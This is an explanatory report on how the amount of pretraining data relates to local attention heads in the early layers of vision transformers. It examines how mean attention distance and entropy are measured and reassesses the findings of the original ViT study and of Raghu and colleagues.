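# Pretraining data scale and local attention heads in the early layers of vision transformers

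## How a vision transformer attends, and how the reach of a head is measured

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches and processes them with the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the plain form and showed that, given enough training images, it could match or beat the convolutional networks that then dominated image recognition. A convolutional network combines only neighbouring pixels in its early layers, whereas each patch in a ViT can draw information from every other patch from the first layer on. The ViT must therefore learn any preference for nearby patches during training.

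Researchers soon began to ask how much data it takes to produce that preference and whether accuracy depends on it. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, examined ViTs after pretraining, the long first round of training on a large general dataset. In models pretrained on about 300 million images, the lowest layers contained some attention heads (parallel units within a layer, each with its own pattern of attention) that attended to their close surroundings and others that attended across the whole image. The first published plot of attention distances had already shown this mixture. Large models pretrained on only 1.3 million images lacked the local heads and also classified less accurately. One may have caused the other, or both may share a cause. Assessing these explanations requires knowing what a head computes and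 how its locality is measured.

### From picture to patches

The standard input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Dividing it into patches of 16 by 16 pixels gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned matrix turns into a vector of fixed length. The model places one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The class token does not correspond to any part of the image, and its final state is the input to the classifier.

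ViTs come in named sizes. In the original study, Base has 12 layers with 12 heads per layer and 86 million parameters, Large has 24 layers with 16 heads per layer and 307 million parameters, and Huge has 32 layers with 16 heads per layer and 632 million parameters. A number after the size gives the patch width in pixels, so L/16 means the Large model with 16-pixel patches.

Self-attention on its own ignores order. If one shuffled the 196 patches, the layer would return the same vectors, shuffled in the same way. The model therefore learns a vector for each slot of the grid, called a position embedding, and adds it to the vector of the patch in that slot. At the start of training, these embeddings carry no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the model has to learn all of it from examples. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that, after training, patches close together had similar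 embeddings, as did patches in the same row or column. Leaving the embeddings out of a B/16 model lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 64.2 to 61.4 percent, measured with a linear classifier fitted to five labelled images per class. One-dimensional, two-dimensional and relative schemes performed almost equally well.

Many recent ViTs use rotary position encodings instead of added embeddings. As Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, these encodings rotate the queries and keys (the vectors a head compares, described below) in every layer, by angles that depend on the patch's row and column. The team shuffled the internal position features between patches in four models with added embeddings, without changing the image. ImageNet accuracy dropped by 24 to 31 points, so these models rely on position when they classify. In a supervised Base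 model with added embeddings, the spatial structure of the patch vectors was at 93 percent of its peak on entry to the third layer, whereas rotary models built theirs up over the first few layers. Most of the evidence on local heads and data scale comes from models with added embeddings, so it may not apply to the lowest layers of rotary models.

### What one head computes

For each patch, a head multiplies the incoming vector by three learned matrices and obtains a query, a key and a value. The query of patch *i* meets the key of every patch *j* in a dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. The head then converts these products into weights:

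$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{D_h}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{D_h}\right)}$$

$D_h$ is the number of entries in the query vector, 64 in both the Base and the Large model, and dividing by its square root keeps the products from growing too large. The exponential makes every weight positive, and dividing by their sum makes the weights of each query add up to 1. The head's output for patch *i* is the average of all the values, weighted by $A_{ij}$. The layer joins the outputs of its heads, multiplies them by another learned matrix, and adds the result to the input vector. This addition is called the residual connection. A small network then processes each patch separately.

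The attention formula has no distance term, so any preference for nearby patches must come from the input vectors and the learned matrices. In the first layer, each vector is the sum of a patch's content and its position embedding. Ignoring a normalisation step, the dot product of query and key is therefore the sum of four terms: content with content, content with position, position with content, and position with position. If training shapes the matrices so that the last term is large for neighbouring positions and small for distant ones, the head attends locally regardless of the image. Content can also favour nearby patches, since neighbours often look alike, but this effect varies from image to image.

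A convolution does not have to learn any of this. It slides a small block of learned weights, typically 3 by 3, across the image, and each output combines only the nine positions under the block. Two stacked layers reach five positions across, and three reach seven. *ConViT* (d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes two hard constraints on the weights: locality, and weight sharing, which means the same weights apply everywhere in the image. Assumptions like these, fixed before training, make up a model's inductive bias. They let a network learn from fewer examples, because it does not have to discover from data that adjacent pixels belong together, but they can become a disadvantage when data is plentiful.

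A ViT still shares some built-in structure with a convolutional network. Cutting the image into patches groups neighbouring pixels, and the small network after each attention step processes every patch separately and in the same way. Attention can also reproduce a 3 by 3 convolution exactly, as Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi proved in work that d'Ascoli and colleagues build on. This takes nine heads with suitable terms for relative position, each attending to one cell of the block. A ViT may therefore learn something close to a convolution, but only through training.

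### Mean attention distance

The usual measure of a head's reach is its mean attention distance. Let $p_i$ be the centre of patch *i* in pixels and *N* the number of patches. For one image,

$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} A_{ij}\, \lVert p_i - p_j \rVert$$

The inner sum is the average distance from one query patch to the patches it attends to, weighted by attention. The outer sum averages over all query patches. Researchers then average over a set of images to get one number per head. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used 128 images, and Raghu and colleagues used 5,000. Dosovitskiy and colleagues liken this number to the receptive field size of a convolutional network, which is the size of the image area that can influence one output.

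The natural baseline for interpreting a distance of 60 pixels is the uniform baseline, the score of a head that attends equally to all patches. The figures below are the writer's own calculations from the formula, not results from the papers. On a 14 by 14 grid, two patches picked at random are *a* columns apart with probability 2(14 − *a*)/196, or 14/196 when *a* is zero, and the same holds for rows. Averaging $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ over all combinations gives 7.28 patch widths, or about 116 pixels. If a head instead attends equally to the 3 by 3 block around the query, one of the nine distances is zero, four are one patch width and four are $\sqrt{2}$ patch widths. Their average is 1.07 patch widths, or about 17 pixels.

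| Where each patch's attention goes | Distance in pixels, 16-pixel patches (14 × 14) | Distance in pixels, 32-pixel patches (7 × 7) | Normalised entropy, 14 × 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the patch itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All on the adjacent patch | 16 | 32 | 0 |
| Equally over the surrounding 3 × 3 block | 17 | 34 | 0.42 |
| Half on itself, half equally over all patches | 58 | 58 | 0.63 |
| All on a patch seven columns away | 112 | not possible | 0 |
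| Equally over all patches | 116 | 116 | 1 |

The values for the 3 by 3 block apply to interior patches. Patches at the border of the image have fewer neighbours, which lowers the average over the whole grid slightly, to 16.7 and 32.4 pixels.

Increasing the patch size from 16 to 32 pixels doubles the score of a head confined to its immediate neighbours, but leaves the uniform baseline almost unchanged because the image is as wide as before. A head with a score of 34 pixels in a B/32 model may be restricted to adjacent patches, while the same score in an L/16 model means an average reach of about two patches. Plots in pixels therefore need care when they compare models with different patch sizes, especially at low scores, which matter most for claims about local heads.

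Papers also use different units of distance. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (Santiago Toledo and Martínez, 2026) uses an 8 by 8 grid and divides every distance by the diagonal between opposite corner patches. The baseline, which is the average distance under uniform attention, is then about 0.418 (again the writer's arithmetic). On a 14 by 14 grid, the same scaling would give a baseline of 0.396. Other groups scale the grid to a square of side 1, which gives a baseline between 0.52 and 0.56, depending on whether the square passes through the outer edges or the centres of the border patches. Raw scores from different papers therefore can't be compared without their baselines.

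### Attention entropy

Distance gives the extent of a head's attention and leaves out how concentrated it is. Attention entropy supplies that. Divided by its largest possible value, it runs from 0 to 1:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N \ln N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} A_{ij} \ln A_{ij}$$

A head scores 0 if it puts each query's whole weight on one patch and 1 if it spreads the weight equally over all patches. Entropy does not depend on distance, so shuffling the attended patches around the image would not change it.

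The table shows why neither mean distance nor entropy is enough on its own. A head that sends all its attention seven columns away, to the right from the left half of the image and to the left from the right half, has a mean distance of 112 pixels. Uniform attention has nearly the same mean distance, but entropy clearly separates the two because the first head attends to a single patch and the second spreads its attention evenly over the whole image. Entropy cannot separate a head fixed on an adjacent patch from one fixed on a distant patch, since both score 0, but mean distance can. The head in the 58-pixel row keeps half of its attention on the query patch, although its mean distance, about a quarter of the image's width, suggests attention at middle range.

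Santiago Toledo and Martínez plot each head by distance and entropy, and count it as both local and concentrated when both values are low. *A Closer Look at Self-Supervised Lightweight Vision Transformers* (2022) had already compared the distributions of these two measures head by head in small models. Entropy also depends on the grid. Equal attention over nine patches scores 0.42 when there are 196 patches and 0.56 when there are 49.

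### Heads that the averages confuse

The two measures together still discard direction, which matters in trained models. In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2023) compared B/16 models from six training methods, some of which used human labels or image captions and some neither. For every head, they shifted each patch's attention map to put the query patch at the centre, then averaged the maps across all patches in 5,000 ImageNet images. They found several kinds of local head. Strict local heads attend almost entirely to the query's own position, soft local heads attend to a wider neighbourhood around it, and axial local heads attend along a row or column. A new kind, the offset local head, attends to a spot next to the query, always in the same horizontal or vertical direction.

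An offset head fixed on the patch immediately to the right has a mean distance of 16 pixels, and a soft head that averages over the 3 by 3 block has a mean distance of 17, so the two would look almost identical on a plot of distances even though they have different functions. Walmer and colleagues argue that the symmetrical head can detect that a feature is nearby but not on which side, whereas an offset head allows a test for two features in a particular arrangement, which a convolution performs automatically. Entropy would distinguish these two heads if the offset head is sharp, but it would not distinguish a head fixed on the right-hand neighbour from one fixed on the left. Walmer and colleagues found offset heads in every model they examined and concluded that ViTs fundamentally need them. That seems too strong, because finding the heads in every model is evidence that they are useful,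 but showing that they are necessary would require testing a model deprived of them.

d'Ascoli and colleagues offer a cleaner vocabulary for the problem. In their purely positional heads, the weight on a patch at offset $\delta$ from the query is proportional to $\exp(-\alpha \lVert \delta - \Delta \rVert^2)$, where $\Delta$ is the centre of attention and $\alpha$ the strength with which attention gathers around it. Mean attention distance runs the two together: it rises when the centre moves away from the query, and usually also when attention spreads out around a centre that stays put. A sharp head whose centre lies far off is "global" by its score, but it does not gather information from across the image.

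A head that attends only to its own patch has an attention distance of zero, the lowest possible. It takes in nothing from neighbouring patches, so it does not do what an early convolution does. A low minimum distance in a layer is therefore weaker evidence of convolution-like processing than it looks. Scores around one patch width would be stronger evidence, and the attention maps would be better still.

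The class token has no position, so any distance to it would be arbitrary, and analysts leave it out. Without it, the weights of a query add up to less than 1. Santiago Toledo and Martínez rescale the remaining weights so that they add up to 1 again. Maithra Raghu, lead author of the 2021 study, wrote a function for the measure, *Mean attention distance* (2022), that multiplies whatever weights it receives by the distances without rescaling them. In a comment beneath the code, a reader asks whether it should rescale them. Roy Gosthipaty and Paul (2022), in *Investigating Vision Transformer representations*, a tutorial for the Keras software library, also remove the class token without rescaling the remaining weights.

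Omitting the rescaling makes heads look more local than they are. Suppose a head gives half its weight to the class token and spreads the other half evenly over the image. Its distance is 116 pixels with rescaling and 58 without. A head that gave nearly all its weight to the class token would appear strictly local. It is unclear from the published code how much this affects any particular plot, because a user could rescale the weights beforehand.

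The reach of a single head also doesn't fully describe how information travels through the network, because information passes through many layers and by routes other than attention. The residual connection carries each patch's own vector forward whatever the heads do, so a layer whose heads all attend globally still passes on local information. Raghu and colleagues measured how strongly the central position of a layer's output responds to each part of the input image, and found a marked dependence on the central patch. The dependence was far weaker when they took the same measurement inside the attention step, before the residual addition.

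Local attention can also carry information over long distances when it is repeated across layers, as convolution does. *Beyond Head Importance* (2026) tested this in video transformers by keeping either the half of the heads with the shortest spatial distances or the half with the longest, then disturbing one location and tracing the effect on distant ones. In early layers, the long-distance half transmitted the disturbance more strongly, but the short-distance half gradually overtook it in deeper layers. Video models differ from image classifiers, but in both, mean attention distance measures a head's reach within a single layer, so having many local heads does not necessarily prevent a model from combining information across distant parts of an image.

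### The three pretraining sets

The comparisons of data scale use three labelled image collections, all of which Dosovitskiy and colleagues used. ImageNet-1k, often called ImageNet, has 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. It is a subset of ImageNet-21k, which has 14 million images in 21,000 classes. JFT-300M has 303 million images in 18,000 classes, about 230 times as many images as ImageNet-1k. Because JFT-300M is internal to Google, outside researchers cannot retrain on it to check the findings that depend on it.

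The pretraining runs also differ in more than dataset size. In the original study, the L/16 model was trained for up to 14 passes over JFT-300M, or some 4.2 billion image presentations, while training on ImageNet-1k ran for 300 passes, or about 390 million presentations. The ImageNet runs also used dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), which the JFT runs did not, and three times as much weight decay (a penalty on large weights). A difference between a model trained on JFT-300M and one trained on ImageNet-1k may therefore reflect the number of distinct images, the length of training, the content and labels of the dataset, or the dropout and weight decay.

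## The original ViT study: local and global heads after pretraining on 300 million images

Dosovitskiy and colleagues passed 128 images through a trained ViT and plotted each head's mean attention distance against the depth of its layer. Each layer had 16 heads, so a 24-layer Large model gives 384 dots, one per head.

In the lowest layers, attention distance varies widely between heads. Some attend to most of the image, while others attend to small regions at or near the query patch. The short distances disappear in higher layers, and most heads in the second half of the network attend widely. In *Transformers for Image Recognition at Scale*, a summary for Google's research blog, Houlsby and Weissenborn (2020) put the mixed layers at depths 0 to 5 and the purely global ones at depths 10 to 20. They add that a mix of local and global features can help a model generalise, though the study did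 not test this.

Each dot is an average over 128 images. A very low average rules out long distances on most images, because distances are never negative. For example, a head with an average of 20 pixels could have reached the uniform baseline of 116 pixels on at most 22 images. A dot in the middle of the range is harder to interpret, because the head may attend at middle range on every image, or locally on some images and globally on others.

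The plot's caption does not name the pretraining set, but it was probably JFT-300M. The companion plot is for a model with a convolutional front end, and the study lists training runs for such models only on JFT-300M. The observation does not depend on one network, since the JFT-300M models of Raghu and colleagues had the same mixture of local and global heads.

### Distance and depth in later models

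Dosovitskiy and colleagues write that attention distance increases with depth for all heads. Each head belongs to one layer and has no counterpart in the next, so this must mean that the whole distribution of heads shifts toward longer distances in deeper layers. Later work supports this trend for some models, but not as a general rule.

*AttentionViz* (2023), a visualisation study, shows the trend in detail in a ViT with 32-pixel patches. Four heads in layers 1 and 2 link each patch to its nearest neighbour on the left, right, above and below. In layers 3 and 4, similar heads attend to all the patches in the same row or column.

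In all six models that Walmer and colleagues studied, the initial layers had more global heads, and attention distances then fell around layers 3 to 6 instead of rising steadily with depth. Distances rose again in the later layers of models trained with labels, captions or comparisons between images, and their last layers contained only global heads. But the two models trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images kept a diverse range of heads through the last layer.

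*Growing to See* (2026) reports a more recent exception in models trained with DINOv3, a method that needs no labels. The standard model had its shortest attention distance around layer 11, while models grown during pretraining reached their local phase much earlier, around layers 3 to 6. The training method and how the network is built up can therefore both shift the local phase, so an analysis of only the first two layers could miss local heads in later layers.

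### A ResNet in front of the transformer

In the 2020 study, Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained hybrid models, which serve as a control for studying what the local heads do. In a hybrid, a ResNet (a standard convolutional network with residual connections) processes the image first, and the transformer receives its output instead of raw patches. The hybrid R50+ViT-L/16 reduces the image to the same 14 by 14 grid as the plain ViT-L/16, so attention distances in the two are directly comparable. However, each vector on the hybrid's grid already contains information that convolutions have gathered from the surrounding area.

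Highly local attention was less pronounced in the hybrid. Dosovitskiy and colleagues took this as a sign that the local heads of a plain ViT may serve a similar function to the early layers of a convolutional network. The hybrid's ResNet processes local features before the transformer, which would then have less need for local attention.

This is a reasonable control. The plain L/16 and its hybrid share the transformer design, the pretraining data and the listed training settings, and they differ in the direction that the convolution reading predicts. But the evidence is a visual comparison of two plots, with no count of local heads and no repeated training runs. The difference is also a matter of degree. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), a survey that reprints the comparison, describes the early heads of both models as attending over short to long distances, with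 a wider range in the plain ViT.

Another possible explanation is that neighbouring outputs of a ResNet draw on overlapping areas of the image, so attending to an adjacent position adds little new information. Local attention would then be less useful in a hybrid, whatever the local heads of a plain ViT compute. The hybrid's first attention layer also comes after extensive visual processing, which arguably makes it more comparable to a middle layer of a plain ViT, where attention distances are longer anyway. On that view, the control shows that local attention belongs to the early stages of processing, but not that the local heads compute what a convolution computes.

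The heads in *AttentionViz* are better evidence on this last point because they are offset heads, which preserve direction as a convolution does. Together with the residual connection, which supplies the centre, the four heads cover five of the nine cells of a 3 by 3 block. But they are spread over two layers and miss the diagonal neighbours, so they only resemble a convolution.

A stronger test would disable the local heads and measure how much performance drops. Dosovitskiy and colleagues did not do this. *Beyond Head Importance* reports that in video transformers, heads with shorter attention distances tend to be more important to the model, so short-range attention is unlikely to be useless in general. The paper does not establish whether the important heads act as convolutions.

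### What the ResNet did for accuracy

If a plain ViT learns its own substitute for early convolutions, adding real convolutions should not help much. As a rough check, the table gives the study's ImageNet accuracies, in percent, after pretraining on JFT-300M. For the hybrids, the number after the slash is the factor by which the ResNet shrinks the image.

| Transformer | Passes over JFT-300M | Plain ViT | With ResNet-50 in front | Difference |
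|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | 7 | 80.73 | 84.90 | +4.17 |
| B/16 | 7 | 84.15 | 85.58 | +1.43 |
| L/32 | 7 | 84.37 | 85.68 | +1.31 |
| L/16 | 7 | 86.30 | 86.60 | +0.30 |
| L/16 | 14 | 87.12 | 87.12 | 0.00 |

Adding a ResNet front end raised the score of the smallest model, B/32, by more than four points but didn't improve L/16 after 14 passes over the pretraining data. Extra computation explains only some of the gain for B/32. The ResNet nearly doubles the computation needed to pretrain that model, but the plain L/32 used almost twice as much computation as the B/32 hybrid and still scored lower. Dosovitskiy and colleagues called it somewhat surprising that the gap disappeared in the larger model, because one might expect convolutional processing to help at any size.

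The pattern fits the idea that a large model with enough data learns local processing for itself, but some of the ResNet's benefit to B/32 may come from better processing within each patch rather than from local heads. A ResNet works on the pixels inside each patch, while attention heads only move information between patches. A plain ViT has to compress each patch in a single linear step, and a 32×32-pixel patch contains four times as many pixels as a 16×16 one.

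In *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better*, Xiao, Singh and colleagues (2021) traced the difficulty of training ViTs to this linear step. They replaced it with a stack of five to seven convolutions and removed one transformer layer to keep computation the same. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by about one to two points, training converged faster, and the models became less sensitive to the choice of optimiser. The gain appeared across model sizes and with both ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k as training data.

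By contrast, the ResNet in the 2020 hybrids has 40 convolutional layers, and Xiao and colleagues remark that it brought no improvement over the plain ViT. That is true of L/16 after 14 passes, but the smaller hybrids did improve on the plain ViT. Their conjecture that a few early convolutions strike a better balance than 40 may still be right. Testing it directly would require training both front ends on the same data, and the 2020 study lists no hybrid trained on ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k, where built-in convolutions would probably help most.

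### Accuracy by pretraining set

Dosovitskiy and colleagues ran two experiments on the amount of data. In one they pretrained the same architectures on ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-21k and JFT-300M, and then fine-tuned each model on ImageNet, meaning that they continued its training on that task, at a higher resolution of 384 by 384 pixels. The models pretrained on ImageNet-1k went through this step as well, on the same images again, because the higher resolution improves accuracy. To give the smaller datasets a fair chance, the team tuned three forms of regularisation (measures against overfitting): weight decay, dropout and label smoothing, which softens the target labels. The resulting ImageNet accuracies, in percent, were:

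| Pretraining set | B/32 | B/16 | L/32 | L/16 | H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k (1.3 million images) | 73.38 | 77.91 | 71.16 | 76.53 | not reported |
| ImageNet-21k (14 million) | 81.28 | 83.97 | 80.99 | 85.15 | 85.13 |
| JFT-300M (303 million) | 80.73 | 84.15 | 84.37 | 87.12 | 88.04 |

After pretraining on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet-1k, L/16 trailed B/16 by 1.4 points on the ImageNet test, despite having more than three times as many parameters. It led by 1.2 points after pretraining on ImageNet-21k and by 3.0 points after JFT-300M. With ImageNet-1k pretraining, L/16 also trailed on four of the five other test sets in the comparison, all except a collection of flower photographs.

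Most of the improvement came well before 300 million images. L/16 gained 8.6 points when pretraining moved from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k, and another 2.0 with the move to JFT-300M. The second step mostly helped the larger models. Among the Base models, B/16 gained only 0.2 points and B/32 lost 0.6.

The team compared ViT with Big Transfer (BiT), a family of large ResNets pretrained on the same datasets. Houlsby and Weissenborn report that ViT did significantly worse than BiT after pretraining on ImageNet-1k, about equally well after ImageNet-21k, and better after JFT-300M. They also compare ViT's best ImageNet-only score, 77.9 percent, with the 85.8 percent of the best convolutional network then trained without extra data. In their view, ViT overfitted because it had no built-in knowledge about images.

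The runs differ in more than the number of images. Longer training alone raised L/16's score from 86.30 percent after 7 passes over JFT-300M to 87.12 after 14. With the shorter run, its lead over ImageNet-21k pretraining would have been 1.2 points instead of 2.0. ImageNet-21k is also more closely related to the test, because it includes the ImageNet-1k images used for fine-tuning, while JFT-300M has different classes and comes from a different source.

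### Random subsets of JFT-300M

The other experiment removes the differences in source and labelling. Dosovitskiy and colleagues drew random subsets of 9, 30 and 90 million images from JFT-300M and trained models on each subset and on the full set. They kept the same hyperparameters throughout and added no regularisation for the smaller subsets, so that they could compare the architectures themselves rather than how well each had been tuned. They did use early stopping, taking each model at the point where its validation accuracy was highest.

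To save computation, they skipped fine-tuning and measured few-shot accuracy instead. They kept the network frozen and fitted a linear classifier to its output for a small number of labelled ImageNet images. This accuracy measures how useful the learned features are with little further training, and is not comparable with the fine-tuned accuracies above.

The ResNets did better than the vision transformers with little pretraining data, but levelled off sooner as the data grew. ViT-B/32, which runs slightly faster than a 50-layer ResNet, did much worse than that ResNet on 9 million images and better on 90 million or more. The same reversal occurred between ViT-L/16 and a 152-layer ResNet of double width.

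Since all the subsets come from the same collection, this is better evidence than the three-dataset comparison that the number of images matters. However, early stopping lets the length of training vary with the subset, so the number of images may not be the only difference. The settings were also fixed, so the results don't show how well a ViT could do on 9 million images with a recipe designed for that amount.

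Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that the convolutional inductive bias is useful for smaller datasets, but that learning the relevant patterns from data is sufficient, and even beneficial, for larger ones. The reversal supports this conclusion for whole architectures. Attributing the reversal to locality would require more evidence, because ResNets also differ from ViTs in sharing spatial weights across the image and reducing resolution in stages. Any of these properties could help when images are scarce.

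Attention distances for models trained on less data would have helped to narrow this down, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues plotted none for models trained on ImageNet alone or on the JFT subsets. They related the amount of data to accuracy and found local heads in a model trained on ample data, but they did not test whether the heads depended on the amount of data. Their results are consistent with L/16 learning the same local heads from 1.3 million images and overfitting in some other part of the network. Training hyperparameters may also shape the heads, since the study found that they affected the pattern of similarity among position embeddings, which local attention can use. Raghu and colleagues compared heads with and without large-scale pretraining in 2021.

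## The same models trained on ImageNet alone: large ones lose their local heads

Raghu and colleagues measured attention distances in B/32, L/16 and H/14, both pretrained on JFT-300M and trained only on ImageNet-1k. With ImageNet-1k alone, L/16 and H/14 lacked local heads in their lowest layers, but B/32 still had them. The two larger models also classify much less accurately without large-scale pretraining, so the team suggested that using local information in early layers is important for strong performance.

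### The measurements

Every model received 5,000 images from the ImageNet validation set. For the JFT versions, these images came from outside their training collection, which could have changed how they attend. This probably had little effect, because Raghu and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the internal representations of images from the two collections.

For each layer, they sorted the heads by mean attention distance and plotted the values as a curve. The curve starts low and climbs if the layer mixes local and global heads, and stays high if all its heads are global. Heads in separately trained models have no one-to-one correspondence, so it is sensible to compare their sorted distributions, though this can't show what happened to any particular head.

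The uniform baseline is about 116 pixels for all three models. By the writer's calculation, a head that attends equally to the 3 by 3 block around the query scores 15 pixels in H/14, 17 in L/16 and 34 in B/32. The study gives the distances only as curves and sets no threshold for calling a head local, so the finding is qualitative.

After pretraining on JFT-300M, the two lowest layers contained both short-distance and long-distance heads, and the two highest layers contained only long-distance ones. After training on ImageNet-1k alone, L/16 and H/14 had no local heads in the two lowest layers. Raghu and colleagues concluded that a ViT without enough data "does not learn to attend locally" in its earlier layers. They note in the appendix that B/32 is an exception, since it learned to attend locally from 1.3 million images.

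### What the absence covers

The plots include only the two lowest and two highest layers of each model, which hold 64 of the 384 heads in L/16 and 64 of the 512 in H/14. Local heads could well exist in the layers between, since Walmer and colleagues later found that attention distances in several B/16 models dropped around layers 3 to 6. The ImageNet-only L/16 may have no local heads at all, or it may form them a few layers later than the JFT version does, which would be a much milder defect.

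It is also unclear whether the large models ever had local heads. An untrained head has no systematic preference for nearby patches, so its score should start close to the uniform baseline. A large model without local heads may have stayed near that baseline throughout training, or it may have formed some local heads early and lost them later. Measuring the heads at intervals during training would distinguish these possibilities, but the study reports only finished models.

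The class token could also distort the comparison. If the team removed it without rescaling the remaining weights, a head that gives most of its attention to that token would look local. If pretraining on JFT-300M produced more such heads, they would account for part of the measured difference between the two versions. They are unlikely to account for all of it, because the first-layer heads with the shortest distances also produced the features most like those of early ResNet layers, and attention to the class token alone would not produce such features.

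### Does accuracy follow the local heads?

The argument that local heads are linked to accuracy depends on all three models. Without JFT-300M, L/16 and H/14 lack local heads and perform much worse, but B/32 keeps its local heads and, according to Raghu and colleagues, performs similarly with or without the dataset. The table below shows the heads alongside the fine-tuned ImageNet accuracies, in percent, from the 2020 study.

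| Model | Pretraining set | Local heads in the two lowest layers | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | ImageNet-1k | yes | 73.38 |
| B/32 | JFT-300M | yes | 80.73 |
| L/16 | ImageNet-1k | no | 76.53 |
| L/16 | JFT-300M | yes | 87.12 |
| H/14 | ImageNet-1k | no | not reported |
| H/14 | JFT-300M | yes | 88.04 |

These accuracies contradict the description of B/32. B/32 gained 7.4 points from JFT-300M, compared with 10.6 for L/16. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) reports the same four accuracies for B/32 and L/16 to within 0.03 points, so a misprint in the earlier table does not explain the contradiction. "Similar performance" would fairly describe B/32 pretrained on ImageNet-21k and on JFT-300M, where the larger set brought no improvement, but Raghu and colleagues specify the smaller ImageNet set.

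A weaker version of their argument still holds. L/16 did gain more than B/32, and the difference is clearer in error rates, since JFT-300M pretraining removed 45 percent of L/16's errors and 28 percent of B/32's. But B/32 gained about 70 percent as many points as L/16 without going from missing local heads to having them. Most of B/32's gain must have come from something else, and the same may be true of L/16's.

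The extra 3.2 points that L/16 gained could be partly an effect of local heads, but model size is an equally good explanation. In the 2020 results, the two Base models gained 6.2 and 7.4 points from JFT-300M, and the two Large models gained 10.6 and 13.2. Larger models have more capacity to use extra data, whether or not their heads are local. L/32 had the largest gain, and it would be useful to know whether it also lacked local heads after training on ImageNet-1k, but Raghu and colleagues did not include that model.

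Among the models trained on ImageNet-1k alone, B/32 has local heads but scores 3.2 points below L/16, which lacks them. Early local heads are therefore not enough to make a model score higher. The comparison is a little uneven because B/32's larger patches preserve less detail, and B/16 beats B/32 by 4.5 points on the same data. B/16 would be a better comparison for L/16, since it has the same patch size and scored higher after training on ImageNet-1k. If the ImageNet-only B/16 had local heads, that would support the suggestion that they matter. Raghu and colleagues used such a model to study residual connections but published no attention distances for it.

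The 2020 study reports no ImageNet-1k accuracy for H/14 to compare, but Raghu and colleagues provide other evidence that the large ImageNet-only models learned poorer features. They froze L/16 and H/14 and fitted linear classifiers to the output of each layer, using ten labelled ImageNet images per class. In the middle layers, the JFT versions were about 30 percentage points more accurate, even though the other versions had been trained only on ImageNet classes.

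A gap of that size in the middle layers could come from a fault that starts in the first two layers and spreads upward, but overfitting throughout the large models would also be expected to produce one. The classifiers measure how well each layer's output separates the classes, so their results can't be used to determine which layer the problem started in.

The attention distances in the table describe models after pretraining, while the accuracies describe models after fine-tuning. This mismatch is probably harmless. Raghu and colleagues compared representations before and after fine-tuning and found that the first four or five layers changed very little, even for medical and satellite images, so the early heads of the fine-tuned models are likely to resemble those in the plots.

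### What changed besides the number of images

The table compares the data and training recipes for L/16, using the 2020 study's settings and assuming that the 2021 models followed them. The last two numerical rows are this report's own calculations, based on 4,096 images per batch.

| | JFT-300M | ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct images | 303 million | 1.3 million |
| Classes | 18,000 | 1,000 |
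| Dropout | no | yes |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Passes over the data | 14 | 300 |
| Image presentations | 4.2 billion | 0.39 billion |
| Updates to the weights | about 1 million | about 95,000 |

The ImageNet model therefore had about one eleventh as many updates to move its heads away from their initial, roughly uniform reach. Training longer on the same images might produce local heads, or it might only make the model overfit more. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of having fewer images from that of training for fewer updates.

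Weight decay could affect the heads more directly. It penalises large entries in the query and key matrices, and smaller entries give smaller dot products. When the dot products are all close to zero, the softmax makes the attention weights nearly uniform. Tripling the weight decay could therefore hold heads near the uniform baseline regardless of how many images the model sees. The labels might matter too, since 18,000 classes may require distinctions that 1,000 classes do not, and some of those could depend on fine local detail.

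The smaller B/32 formed local heads when trained on ImageNet alone. If it had the same training recipe as L/16, then 1.3 million images, 1,000 classes, 95,000 updates and the higher weight decay are not enough, even together, to prevent local heads. In that case, some property of L/16 must also have contributed to their absence.

Model size is an obvious possible explanation. L/16 has 307 million parameters, or about 236 per ImageNet-1k image, compared with about 66 per image for a Base model. With JFT-300M, L/16 has roughly one parameter per image. A model this large relative to its data may be able to fit the ImageNet training labels without learning general-purpose local features. If so, overfitting would explain both the missing heads and the low accuracy, and the missing heads would not be the cause of the low accuracy.

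But B/32 also has larger patches, which may make local attention easier to learn. A head has to learn from examples which pairs of query and key positions are close together, and the 49 positions of B/32 form 2,401 pairs, while the 196 positions of L/16 form 38,416. Neighbours also start with more influence on the coarser grid. If a head initially spreads its attention evenly, the 3 by 3 block around an interior patch receives 18 percent of the weight in B/32 and less than 5 percent in L/16. No experiment in the study tests whether patch size has this effect.

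The loss of local heads in large models could equally be due to their size or to their smaller patches. Testing two further models would separate these explanations: B/16, which combines the smaller network with the smaller patches, and L/32, which combines the larger network with the larger patches. If model size is responsible, B/16 should have local heads after training on ImageNet-1k and L/32 should not. If patch size is responsible, the result should be the reverse.

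To isolate the effect of the number of images, one would train L/16 on 1.3 million images drawn at random from JFT-300M, with the same labels, regularisation and number of updates as the full run. This would remove most of the differences in the table. The model would still see each image more often than in the full run, thousands of times, but that is unavoidable when training equally long on fewer images.

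### Between 1.3 million and 300 million images

The distances were measured at only two data sizes, so they can't establish where the change occurs. Local heads in L/16 might appear gradually as the data grows, or all at once at some threshold in the 230-fold range between the two sizes, and the phrase "not enough data" is consistent with any threshold in that range.

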